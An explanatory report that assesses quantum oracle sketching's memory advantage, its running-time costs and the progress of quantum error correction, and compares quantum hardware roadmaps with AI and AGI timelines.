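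A hundredfold saving in steps is far too small to offset the imagined quantum computer's slower arithmetic. It performs 16-bit multiplications nearly 19 billion times more slowly than one A100-class chip, and each comparison requires many of them. The saving would make up for this only if the text had more than 10²² tokens, over a billion times as many as the example model's entire training set. Classical programs can also use approximate search to skip unimportant comparisons, which would increase the breakeven length further.

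## Can a small quantum computer replace a very large memory?

A slow computer can still be useful if it needs far less memory than any other machine for the same job. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that quantum computers have this memory advantage in three standard forms of data analysis. Their method works without QRAM, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. Two of the team, Preskill and Babbush, have written sceptically about other proposed uses of quantum computers.

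The proven gain is in memory. Amit Hagar, in a newsletter about the result, calls it "a memory compression, not a speedup". A classical computer with enough memory to hold all the data needs a similar number of steps and performs each one much faster.

### Learning from a stream of data

Zhao and colleagues study a setting in which data arrive one sample at a time. The machine updates its memory after each sample and then discards the sample, so it never holds the whole data set. A machine's size is the most memory it uses at any moment.

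One task is to answer a question about the solution of *N* linear equations. In an electrical network, each sample could be a measurement of one resistance and one voltage, and the question could be how much heat certain components give off. Another task is classification. Each sample might be a film review labelled positive or negative, and the machine learns a weight for every word. It then classifies a new review by adding up the weights of its words and checking whether the total is above or below zero. The last task is dimension reduction, which means finding the combination of features that varies most across the data. For blood cells, that could be a combination of genes that separates one cell type from another.

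For the linear equations, the quantum computer needs about *N* samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its size grows only as a power of log *N*. A classical machine with the same number of samples cannot solve the task if its memory grows no faster than *N*^0.99, or *N* to any other power below 1. For a trillion equations, *N*^0.99 is about 760 billion. The theorems for classification and dimension reduction are similar, except that the memory depends on the number of features, such as different words or genes.

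Like the earlier quantum algorithm for linear equations, the method needs sparse data and a modest condition number. Review data is sparse, for example, when each review uses only a small part of the vocabulary. For classification, a new item must also not lie too close to the boundary between the classes. Dimension reduction also requires a rough first guess and a main direction that clearly stands out.

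Zhao and colleagues proved a stronger result for data that change while the underlying rule stays nearly the same, as when reviewers' habits shift but the best word weights don't. A classical machine with too little memory then needs superpolynomially more samples, a number that grows faster than any fixed power of *N*. The proof combines many independent yes-or-no problems into one, which is to determine whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. A machine that does slightly better than guessing on each problem does almost no better than guessing on the combined one. The quantum computer still needs the data to stay stable long enough for it to collect about *N* samples.

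### How samples add up to a query

Quantum algorithms such as Grover search need queries that act on all the items in a superposition at once, but real-world data arrives one item at a time. Quantum oracle sketching builds such a query from single samples. In the simplest case, there are *N* items, each with a yes-or-no property, and the query must flip the sign of every "yes" item's amplitude.

An amplitude can have directions other than positive and negative. It behaves like a clock hand, and half a turn changes its sign. The angle of the hand is called the phase. The machine flips the signs through many small turns:

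1. A sample arrives, for example "item 17, yes".
2. The machine turns the amplitude of item 17 by a small fixed angle and leaves all the others alone. If the sample had been a "no", it would have done nothing.
3. The machine discards the sample and waits for the next one.

Suppose there are a million items and the machine uses 100 million random samples for one query. Each item comes up about 100 times, so the machine turns that item's amplitude by 1.8° each time. For a "yes" item the turns add up to about 180°, which flips the amplitude's sign. The machine has then queried all million items without storing a list of them.

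The result is only approximate because some items come up more often than others. A typical item appears between 90 and 110 times, so its angle can be 18° off. The query error grows with the square of this angle error. Four times as many samples would halve the typical angle error and cut the query error to a quarter, so the query error is roughly *N* divided by the number of samples. Angle errors on different items don't compound, because each rotation affects only one item's amplitude. For random rotations in general, the query error would be about *N*² divided by the number of samples, and the machine in this example would need a million times more data.

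An algorithm usually makes several queries, and each one needs fresh samples. If it makes *Q* queries and can tolerate a total error of ε, each query can contribute an error of ε/*Q* and so needs *NQ*/ε samples. The total number of samples, *M*, is then:

*M* ≈ *Q* × *NQ*/ε = *NQ*²/ε

Ten times as many queries therefore require 100 times as many samples. Zhao and colleagues proved that no other way of turning samples into queries scales better.

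Classiq, a quantum software company, works through the method for four items in its documentation. With 500 samples and equally common items, the expected error is about 0.008. Real data are rarely so even, and an item that appears twice as often turns twice as far. If the frequencies are unknown, the machine needs extra operations to convert the uneven angles into half turns. With these operations, Classiq's test reached a fidelity of about 98%, but it succeeded only about 80% of the time and needed a circuit roughly 8,500 steps deep.

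### Why a classical machine needs the memory

To prove that classical machines need a large memory, Zhao and colleagues constructed a problem in which each useful piece of information is scattered over a block of about *N* noisy samples. The machine has to carry what it learned from one block into the next. With *M* samples there are about *M*/*N* blocks, and a machine with *S* bits of memory can carry at most *S* bits from each to the next. It can therefore gather at most *S* × *M*/*N* bits in total. If a classical computer needs *Q*_C queries to solve the problem, it has to gather at least about that many bits, so:

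*MS* ≥ *NQ*_C

The quantum computer uses about *NQ*² samples for a fixed error. A classical machine that gets the same number of samples must therefore have a memory of at least:

*S* ≥ *Q*_C/*Q*²

This minimum memory is large only if the quantum computer has a better than quadratic advantage in queries. For Grover search, the formula gives a minimum of about one bit, which is no advantage. Zhao and colleagues instead use a form of the Fourier-transform comparison that Aaronson described, which takes a quantum computer a fixed number of queries and a classical computer almost *N*. The minimum classical memory is then almost *N* too. They complete the proof by showing that any machine that can handle the three data-analysis tasks in general could also solve this problem.

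The bound is small for datasets that ordinary computers handle easily. With *Q* = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million items, it requires about 1,000 bits of classical memory, ignoring constants. For a trillion items, it requires a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Real programs may need more, but the proof doesn't show that they must.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the argument might also apply to recommendation systems, because it works for any sufficiently large gap in queries. Dequantization removed the exponential speedup there, but a large polynomial gap in queries could still save a lot of memory.

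Researchers already knew that quantum computers could save memory on some data streams. *How to Design a Quantum Streaming Algorithm* (Kallaugher, Parekh and Voronova, 2024) describes several examples, including one that amounts to a card game. A million people each hold a red or black card, and a machine sees the cards one by one. It then learns how the people are paired, and must work out whether the cards match in at least one pair. A classical machine must remember about 1,000 cards to have a good chance of knowing both cards in some pair, whereas a quantum computer needs only a few dozen qubits.

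That advantage depends on the order of the data. If cards and pairs arrive in a random mixture, a pair turns up early, and a classical machine can store it and wait for its two cards. Zhao and colleagues' result is stronger because it holds for randomly ordered samples, which are more typical of machine learning.

### Getting the answer out

At the end of a classification run, the word weights are stored in the amplitudes of the machine's qubits. To judge a new review, the user needs to know whether the total of its word weights is positive or negative. An ordinary measurement loses the sign, because probabilities are squares of amplitudes and squaring removes the sign. Zhao and colleagues add a qubit that puts the machine into a superposition of holding the answer and holding a known reference state. The two parts interfere, so the measurement results depend on the signs.

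The machine repeats this with randomly chosen measurements and saves the results on an ordinary computer. Each result contains little information, but a classical program can combine them to estimate the total for any review that uses relatively few words. The saved results form a small classical model that can classify any number of new reviews without a quantum computer. This doesn't violate Holevo's bound, because nobody can recover the full list of weights from the model. The method is called interferometric classical shadows.

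Each measurement destroys the quantum state, so the machine must rebuild it from fresh samples. With the simplest readout method, the number of repetitions grows as 1/γ², where γ is the new item's distance from the boundary between the classes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a distance of 10⁻⁴, which requires around 100 million repetitions.

Voronova (2026) proved in *Four Ways to Stream* that this kind of loss can be unavoidable. In a version of the card game where all the cards come first, a quantum memory needs a number of qubits roughly proportional to the number of questions it must answer. With a few qubits, it can answer many questions only if the cards keep repeating so that it can rebuild its state. A classical memory doesn't have this problem because reading it doesn't change it.

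For some streams, a quantum computer saves no memory. Voronova also considers a huge network that arrives one link at a time and consists mainly of loops. These loops are all the same length, and the task is to decide whether that is a given length or twice it. Once the loops are long enough, this takes memory proportional to the size of the network, whether the memory is quantum or classical.

### Film reviews and blood cells

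Zhao and colleagues also estimated the reduction in memory on real data, including film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and measurements of gene activity in single blood cells. They report that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical methods that use ten thousand to a million times as much memory. They found similar reductions on newsgroup posts and on chemical data used in drug discovery.

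None of this ran on a quantum computer, and classical machines cannot fully simulate around 60 logical qubits. The estimates rely on the proof that the quantum method reaches the exact solution given enough samples. Zhao and colleagues calculated that solution with ordinary software and took its accuracy as the quantum computer's. For the classical machines with limited memory, they merged words or genes at random into fewer groups, which made the predictions less accurate. They also tried classical methods that learn which features matter most and track those separately. These raised accuracy by up to about 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes, but by only 0.2 points at the largest sizes tested.

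For *N* reviews and *D* different words, they count the quantum computer's memory as follows, rounding each logarithm up:

logical qubits = 2 log₂(*N* + 2*D*) + log₂(*s* + 1) + 4

Here *s* is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of the data table. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words and no word in more than 30,000 reviews, the total is 36 + 15 + 4, or 55 logical qubits. Doubling all three numbers adds three qubits.

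One unit of classical memory is one stored number. A program that keeps the whole table stores every non-zero entry, which accounts for the millionfold difference. A program that learns from a stream stores one weight per word, which reduces the difference to about ten thousand. Both classical memories are small by today's standards. The larger one holds 60 million numbers (a million times 60), which fill 240 megabytes at four bytes each.

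The count also equates a logical qubit with a stored number, although a logical qubit may consist of hundreds or thousands of physical ones. It leaves out the thousands of processor cores that Babbush and colleagues expected error correction to need. Even one megabyte per core would add up to several gigabytes of memory, more than the classical program needs for the entire task. *On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), a little-known preprint from QDR Labs, also criticises the accounting behind the 60-qubit figure.

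### Memory saved and time spent

Given a time per sample, the formula *M* ≈ *NQ*²/ε can be used to estimate how long the quantum computer would take. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) built circuits for a small DNA-matching task on nine qubits. Processing 1,024 samples required a circuit about 1.09 million steps deep, or around 1,060 steps per sample. At 10 microseconds per step, the speed of Hoefler and colleagues' imagined quantum computer, each sample would take about 10 milliseconds. This is only a rough assumption, because a better circuit could be faster.

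The next table assumes 10 milliseconds per sample, 10 queries and a total error of 0.1, and ignores constants and logarithms. The classical computer stores one four-byte number for each item. The last column gives only the qubits needed to number the items, and the machine would need some more for the computation itself.

| Items (*N*) | Samples | Quantum running time | Classical memory | Qubits to number the items |
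|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10⁹ | 116 days | 4 megabytes | 20 |
| 1 billion | 10¹² | 317 years | 4 gigabytes | 30 |
| 1 trillion | 10¹⁵ | 317,000 years | 4 terabytes | 40 |

With a million items, the quantum computer would run for 116 days to save 4 megabytes of memory. With a trillion, the memory saving would be more significant, but the run would take more than 300,000 years. Increasing the number of items, *N*, enlarges the memory advantage but lengthens the running time in proportion. To process 10¹⁵ samples within a year, the machine would have to handle each one in about 32 nanoseconds.

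These times cover a single run, which ends in one measurement. An item at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary would need around 100 runs, increasing the time from 116 days to 32 years. Ten queries is also a low figure, because the number needed for linear equations grows with the condition number. A condition number of 1,000 means at least about 1,000 queries, and a single run on a million such equations would take around 3,200 years. An A100-class chip would need about five milliseconds, by the formula used earlier for a standard classical method.

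The classical computer would also need less data. About 14 million random samples would cover nearly all of the million items, whereas the quantum computer needs a billion samples even with only 10 queries.

In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a post on the blog Quantum Frontiers, Zhao writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, though this would also take data and processing time on the scale of the universe. Zhao argues that memory-saving applications will probably arrive before code-breaking, which needs about a thousand logical qubits by the best current estimate. That comparison leaves out the number of operations. At 1,060 steps per sample, even the million-item example takes about 10¹² consecutive steps, a million times as many as could run on the million-operation machine that Preskill regards as the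 next milestone.

### Could the running time come down?

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simple estimate from their theorems gives impractically large sample counts for real data. They limit their claims about the real data sets to memory and assume every method has as many samples as it needs. They also think the estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a classifier can label a review correctly even if its internal calculation is inaccurate.

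Markidis's DNA test gives this some support. It described 32 artificial sequences from four families by how often each possible four-letter fragment occurs in them. The task was to match a sequence to another member of its family. With eight queries, the method chose correctly more than 98% of the time using 2,048 samples per query, although the data contained 16,288 fragments. The errors in the similarity scores grew roughly as *Q*²/*M*, much as the theory predicts, but the right family was often still the closest match. The test simulated a very small problem, and it doesn't show how many samples a large one would need.

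The small turns can happen in any order, so a machine could in principle also make many of them at once. If each simultaneous turn needs its own copy of the 40 qubits used to index a trillion items, cutting the running time from 317,000 years to one year would take about 13 million logical qubits. That is still far fewer than a trillion stored numbers, but at a thousand physical qubits per logical qubit, the machine would need about 13 billion physical qubits and would no longer be small.

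The strongest case for the method is a data stream too large to store. Zhao's post mentions the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. If a quantum computer could keep up with such a stream, its slow gates would not matter, because the experiment would determine how long the job took. But one petabyte an hour is about 2.2 trillion bits a second, and the machine imagined by Hoefler and colleagues reads a billion. It would have to be more than 2,000 times faster just to take in the data.

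Current quantum computers also lack a way to receive the stream. Users generally submit a finished program and get the results afterwards, but this method has to accept new data while preserving the quantum state. Markidis instead read the samples on an ordinary computer and wrote all the turns into the program beforehand. This loses the proven memory advantage, because the ordinary computer has to store the program. Merging repeated turns on the same item shortened the circuits, but they were still hundreds of thousands of steps long, far too long for today's machines.

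### How far the result extends to AI

The proof that classical machines need a large memory uses specially constructed data. Zhao and colleagues reply that their quantum method wasn't designed around those cases and works on any data that meet the conditions. An equally general classical method would have to handle the hard cases too. This fairly answers the charge that the problem is contrived, but people who analyse film reviews only need a program that works on film reviews, and the theorem doesn't rule out a classical program that does this with little memory. In their comparisons on real data, Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose classical methods and left specialised ones for future work.

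The models in the theorems are also much simpler than today's AI systems. A linear classifier adds up one weight per word, so it ignores word order and gives "good, not bad" the same score as "bad, not good". Zhao and colleagues' theorems don't cover the non-linear steps between a language model's layers. Zhao's post says the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

Language models need fast memory mainly for their parameters, whereas quantum oracle sketching avoids storing training data. Its small classical model works because the task needs only a simple statistic about each new item. To relieve the shortage of memory chips, someone would have to find a similarly compact replacement for a language model's parameters and show that the quantum computer could produce it in a reasonable time.

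## How close is the hardware, and is that soon enough to affect AI?

Even the million-item example in the previous section needs a quantum computer that stays reliable for a trillion steps. In late 2026, the best machines can protect one or two logical qubits well, or several dozen poorly, for a few thousand operations at most. IBM plans a machine for 2029 that can run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits. That would be a big step for quantum computing, but a single AI chip does more arithmetic in three nanoseconds than the machine's longest program would.

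### How error correction scales

Every error-correcting code has a distance, *d*, which is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without anyone noticing. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, distance 5 any two and distance 7 any three. A larger distance takes more physical qubits, and each extra qubit is another thing that can go wrong. Whether the extra protection outweighs the extra errors depends on how good the parts are. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual rule:

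logical error rate ∝ (*p* / *p*_th)^((*d*+1)/2)

Here *p* is the chance that a physical component fails and *p*_th is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and components fail 0.1% of the time. The ratio *p* / *p*_th is then one tenth, and the exponent is 2 at distance 3, 3 at distance 5 and 4 at distance 7, so each step up in distance makes logical errors ten times rarer. If components failed 2% of the time, each step would double the logical error rate. The improvement per step, Λ (lambda), equals *p*_th / *p*.

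Better components therefore reduce logical errors more than proportionally. Halving *p* makes logical errors 16 times rarer at distance 7 and 256 times rarer at distance 15, with no extra qubits. Increasing the distance instead requires more qubits, with the total growing in proportion to *d*². In many designs, each logical operation also takes longer because the machine must repeat its error checks about *d* times.

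### What failed 0.0005% of the time?

Helios, a quantum computer built by the company Quantinuum, has 98 qubits, each a barium ion held in place by electric fields. Hughes (November 2026) reported in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* that Helios had achieved a "record-low failure rate of just 0.0005%". That is the failure rate per round of error checking on one stored logical qubit, not per gate.

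Lavasani and colleagues stored a logical qubit, checked it for errors 20 times and then read it. With a distance-7 code, which used 73 physical qubits, 3 of 29,000 runs gave the wrong answer, or about 5 failures per million rounds of checking. With only three failures, this rate is uncertain, and the paper's error bars run from 3 to 9 per million. The team also tested random operations on pairs of logical qubits.

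| Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Storage errors per million rounds | Errors per million two-qubit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 1 | – | 950 |
| 3 | 13 | 550 | 700 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 | 70 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 | Too large for Helios |

Each step up in distance made storage errors about 12 times rarer and operation errors about 9 times rarer, though the second figure could be from 5 to 17. Some of this improvement came from fixing leakage, in which an ion slips into an energy level that stands for neither 0 nor 1. At distance 5, laser pulses that pushed the ions back made storage errors eight times rarer.

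The test used only Clifford gates, a limited set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. A general program also needs T gates, from which Toffoli gates can be built, and Lavasani and colleagues have yet to show that T gates improve with distance in the same way. They also worked out the corrections after the experiment had finished, but a real program often needs them while it is running.

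### The distance to 100 million gates

At 5 failures per million gates, a program of 100 million gates would have about 500 failures, and the chance of an error-free run would be about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or effectively zero. This underestimates the failures on Helios, because 5 per million is its storage error rate. At the 70 per million measured for operations, the program would have about 7,000 failures.

For a 90% chance of an error-free run, each gate can fail only about once in a billion times. If each step in distance keeps making operation errors 9 times rarer, a distance-15 code would nearly reach that rate, using 337 physical qubits per logical qubit. Two hundred logical qubits would then take about 67,000 ions, plus those needed to prepare T gates. If the true factor is 17, distance 13 and 253 physical qubits per logical qubit would be enough. If it is 5, the code would need distance 19 and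 541 physical qubits. These estimates assume that nothing damages many qubits at once. Bursts of errors do occur on Helios, and even rare ones could set a minimum error rate that a larger code can't reduce.

The best-known superconducting result is Google's, published in *Nature* as *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*. Its distance-7 code used 101 qubits and had about 1,430 errors per million rounds, and each increase of two in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14 (Λ). On that trend, reaching one storage error in a billion rounds would take distance 45 and around 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 337 for Helios.

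But Google's chip is much faster. *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), a paper on decoding software, reports that a round of error checking takes about a microsecond on superconducting qubits and a few milliseconds on trapped ions or neutral atoms. With one round per gate, 100 million gates in a row would take about two minutes on a superconducting machine and three or four days on an ion machine. A machine with the speed of today's ion traps would be a few hundred times slower than Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer, which already performed far worse than a single A100-class chip.

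### Decoding errors while the computer runs

The checks produce a pattern of indirect clues about which qubits went wrong, and an ordinary computer runs a program called a decoder to work out the most likely errors. The quantum computer can't continue past a T gate until it has the decoder's result, so the decoder has to keep up.

A decoder that falls behind slows the calculation exponentially. If the decoder takes twice as long to process the clues as the machine takes to produce them, a millisecond's worth of clues delays the next T gate by two milliseconds. During that delay, two more milliseconds' worth of clues pile up, so the following gate waits four milliseconds, the one after that eight, and the thirtieth 12 days.

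Superconducting machines give decoders the least time to work. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) cites an experiment in which a decoder kept pace for a million rounds of 1.1 microseconds each, although its answers arrived an average of 63 microseconds late. The experiment used a distance-5 code and only stored a qubit.

*Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes a calculation on Helios in which an Nvidia GPU did the decoding while the program ran. The calculation used a code that packs eight logical qubits into 30 physical ones, which saves qubits but makes the clues about errors harder to interpret. At seven points in the program, the next step depended on a measurement, giving 128 possible paths (Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*).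 In a separate test, GPU decoding cut the error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations.

The experiment shows that the parts work together, including the link to the GPU, but it doesn't show low error rates. At an error rate of 0.719% per layer, a program would typically fail after about 140 layers. The code has distance 3, so it is guaranteed to correct only one error at a time. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) reports that the team's most complex test, of a Toffoli gate, had its final decoding done after the run.

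Slow qubits make GPU decoding easier. Lavasani and colleagues' neural-network decoders took about half a millisecond or less per round on an H100, roughly ten times faster than Helios produces rounds. On a superconducting machine, just sending data to a GPU and back takes about 4 microseconds, long enough for three more rounds. If GPUs become the standard decoders, quantum computers will add to demand for the chips that AI developers are short of.

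### Small algorithms on logical qubits

Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase have run Harrow and colleagues' algorithm for linear equations on logical qubits. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) used it on a toy version of the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the electric field around a set of charges. The answer occupied two logical qubits, so it had four amplitudes. Rewriting the circuit in the available gates left one phase about 20° off, even before any errors occurred. The experiment was designed to test whether extra rounds of error correction would make the result more accurate, and they did. It is not evidence of a speedup, because a problem this small can be solved by hand.

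The same team ran an optimisation algorithm on up to 12 logical qubits, using 97 physical ones. With up to eight logical qubits, the protected version did about as well as the same circuit without error correction, a result Perlin and colleagues call "near-break-even". The largest run, with 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, beat random guessing but did worse than a version with about half as many gates. Their T gates failed about 2.7 times in a thousand, so a program that used more than a few hundred of them would probably go wrong.

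*Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026) reports adding numbers up to five bits long on Helios. Encoding reduced failures for numbers of up to three bits, counting only runs with no detected errors, and made four-bit addition slightly worse. For one-bit numbers, the failure rate fell from 3,500 per million to about 60, with an error bar of 59. In Hoefler and colleagues' scheme, one 16-bit multiplication takes ten additions in a row.

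### IBM's calculation with 70 logical qubits

In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits, with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. It took about 15 minutes, and IBM said classical computers could not practically do it. The task was to draw random samples from the output of a scrambled circuit. This is useful only as a test, but theorists have good reasons to think it is hard for classical computers in general.

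Within weeks, a classical computer had done this particular calculation. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, noticed that the qubits formed an open chain and that the gates between neighbours were of a simple kind. Their program worked along the chain from one end to the other instead of following all 2⁷⁰ amplitudes through time. The largest table it needed had 2³⁵ entries, which fit into the memory of eight GPUs. With 256 H100 GPUs, it calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 of IBM's published samples in 37 minutes. The researchers estimate that the same GPUs could produce samples of the same quality as IBM's in under 11 minutes, less time than the quantum computer needed.

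IBM and Chicago responded by joining the ends of the chain to form a ring. The new circuit, described in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), has 64 logical qubits and 314 T gates. Manabe, Gu and Pan, who are among the paper's co-authors, find that their method can't handle the revised version. For now this is a quantum advantage over the best known classical methods. Some press coverage is out of date. In December, Rojas (2026) still wrote in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that no supercomputer could check the 70-qubit result.

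These logical qubits are also much weaker than the ones useful programs need. The 64 logical qubits used 76 physical ones, and the 12 extra qubits could detect errors but not correct them. Whenever they detected one, the team discarded the run and started again, keeping about 1 run in 2,600. This cut each gate's effective error rate tenfold, to about 200 per million. Martiel and colleagues are 95% confident that the state they produced had a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 would be perfect.

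Throwing away runs works only for short programs. At the same error rate, researchers running a circuit ten times as long would keep about one run in 10³⁴. Martiel and colleagues say that error detection can't be scaled up indefinitely. But the experiment shows that IBM's chips can carry out thousands of operations with useful accuracy, and that researchers can put a lower limit on that accuracy without simulating the result.

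### Neutral atoms

Neutral-atom machines hold single atoms in beams of laser light and move them around to make them interact. Their main attraction is the number of atoms they can hold. Physicists at Caltech trapped an array of 6,100 in 2025, though they did not compute with it. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) describes the best-known calculation with logical qubits, which the company QuEra ran on 48 of them. The code packed three logical qubits into every eight atoms and, like IBM's, could detect errors but not correct them.

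Error correction came later and on a smaller scale. In 2025 a team led from Harvard, using up to 448 atoms, reported that a larger code reduced errors by a factor of about two, close to Google's result and well short of the factor of 12 on Helios. Each round of correction takes milliseconds, as it does with ions, so neutral atoms would suit programs that need many qubits but can run slowly.

### What would useful programs need?

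Two applications have careful published estimates. One is calculating the lowest energy of FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia (figures in the table from Joonho Lee and colleagues, 2021). The other is breaking standard RSA encryption by factoring a 2,048-bit number (figures from Craig Gidney of Google, 2025). The last two rows are for AI and are based on the assumptions of earlier sections.

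| Program | Logical qubits | Gates or steps in total | Average time per gate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of FeMoco | 2,142 | 5.3 billion | About 65 µs | Under 4 days |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit number | About 1,400 | 6.5 billion | Up to 90 µs | Under a week |
| Quantum oracle sketching, a million items | 20, plus working space | 1 trillion | 10 µs | 116 days |
| Training the hundred-billion-parameter model, one multiplication at a time | 10,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10 µs, 21 at once | 9 trillion years |

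Chemistry and code-breaking need about 50 to 65 times as many gates as a 100-million-gate machine can run. Training needs nearly 10¹⁷ times as many gates as they do. Wolf and colleagues put the breakeven point above 10²⁰ parameters, which is still the closest thing to a published estimate for training with a large quantum speedup.

These requirements can fall quickly without any new hardware. Lee and colleagues estimated that FeMoco would take about four million physical qubits. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) puts the number at 6,808, with a running time of 23.6 hours. Cat qubits are superconducting devices designed to make one of the two basic kinds of error very rare, so the code mainly has to correct the other. The estimate assumes that cat qubits work as designed in a machine nobody has built, but a drop of almost 600-fold in five years is still significant.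 The estimate for factoring also fell, from 20 million physical qubits in 2019 to under a million in 2025.

### Company plans, and how earlier plans fared

IBM's main target is Starling, a quantum computer due in 2029. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* (2026), it should run 100 million operations. At 200 Toffoli gates per 16-bit multiplication, that is enough for 500,000 multiplications, which an A100-class chip finishes in 2.6 nanoseconds.

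A search with a quadratic speedup would make better use of the machine. Starling could make a million calls in Babbush and colleagues' generous example, which assumes 100 gates per call. At 10 microseconds per gate, those calls would take 17 minutes. The same search would take about nine hours on one ordinary processor core, or 11 seconds on 3,000 cores.

IBM plans to follow Starling with Blue Jay, which would run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits, in 2033 or later. Google said in 2021 that it wanted a useful error-corrected computer by 2029, and Quantinuum promises a fully fault-tolerant one, Apollo, by 2030. IonQ, which also builds trapped-ion computers, has announced a far more ambitious target of tens of thousands of logical qubits for 2030.

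Companies have a mixed record of meeting such plans. IBM promised chips with 127, 433 and more than 1,000 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and delivered all three on time. But the largest had error rates too high for it to be very useful, and IBM went back to smaller, better chips. IBM also planned a system with more than 4,000 qubits for 2025, but never delivered it in that form. Google expected to beat a supercomputer on a test problem by the end of 2017 and did so in 2019. PsiQuantum, which uses particles of light, spoke of a million qubits by about 2025 and now aims for the end of 2027 at the earliest.

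More recently, IBM has moved faster than planned. In 2025 it expected to connect 1,000 qubits in 2028, but in November 2026 IBM (2026) brought that date forward to 2027 and announced a new version of its Nighthawk chip, built to run 10,000 gates accurately. Companies can often meet their targets for the number of qubits. Starling's target is about error rates, though, and the field has no precedent for going from 10,000 reliable gates to 100 million in about three years.

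DARPA, the US military's research agency, is checking some of these plans. It runs a benchmarking programme to assess whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 that is worth more than it costs. IBM's plan passed two reviews, and in October the company entered Stage C, in which independent experts test the hardware as well as the design (IBM, 2026). DARPA has not yet concluded that the machine will work, and a machine could pass by being useful for chemistry alone.

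Experts who don't sell quantum computers have tended to be more cautious than the companies. In the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey, 32 specialists gave, on average, a 19% to 34% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist within ten years. The survey came before Gidney's lower estimate and the results from Helios, so the same people might well give a higher number today.

### Is any of this for AI?

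Gartner, which forecasts that no large corporate AI workload will run on quantum hardware by 2028, also expects too few logical qubits for economically viable AI algorithms through 2030. That would hold even if IBM met every date on its roadmap, because it would have about 200 logical qubits in 2030, and no published AI algorithm would be economically viable on a machine of that size. Only IonQ's plan, which calls for tens of thousands of logical qubits, would contradict Gartner on the number of qubits, but a machine of that size would still be too slow for AI's arithmetic.

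Optimists can point out that error correction now works better than many people expected. According to Rojas, Robin Blume-Kohout, who helps run a laboratory at Sandia National Laboratories that measures the performance of quantum computers, told reporters that a scaled-up Helios could reach useful reliability with "less than a million physical qubits". Requirements also keep falling, and the memory advantage described by Zhao and colleagues needs only about 60 logical qubits. If all these trends continue, a quantum computer could quite plausibly do valuable chemistry in the early 2030s. The optimists' case for AI is weaker, because even the million-item example would take ten thousand times more steps than Starling is meant to run.

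### Quantum dates beside AI dates

Whether quantum computing comes "soon enough" depends on which decisions it could affect. A sensible cut-off is the end of 2031. An accelerator bought today will be near the end of its working life by then, so a quantum computer that arrives later can't change the return on the data centres that companies are now building. AI rules that governments write this year will probably also need revision by then, for reasons unrelated to quantum computing.

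Some leading AI researchers expect human-level systems well before 2031. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, according to the news site Digg, Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg said "minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, had a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and provisionally put the figure at 65%.

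| Date | Target or forecast | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | Minimal AGI, more likely than not | Legg |
| 2027 | More than 1,000 connected physical qubits | IBM |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 | AGI | Hassabis |
| 2029 | 200 logical qubits, 100 million operations | IBM |
| Through 2030 | Too few logical qubits for viable AI algorithms | Gartner |
| 2033 or later | 2,000 logical qubits, a billion operations | IBM |

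Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and their AGI forecasts could easily be too early, as quantum companies' forecasts have been. Legg has at least kept the same forecast, roughly 2028, for more than a decade. Even if both men are three years too early, AGI would arrive at about the same time as the first quantum computers that can do useful chemistry.

If AI does advance faster than quantum hardware, developers will build the first human-level systems on conventional chips, without processing power from quantum computers. Anyone who wants to speed up, slow down or regulate that process will have to work with GPUs, electricity and algorithms. Very capable AI would then exist before quantum computers and might help to build them. It might also find better quantum algorithms, which is a weakness in any long-range estimate, since all the figures in this section assume currently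 known algorithms. A regulator could reasonably monitor new quantum algorithms for learning without doing much about quantum hardware.

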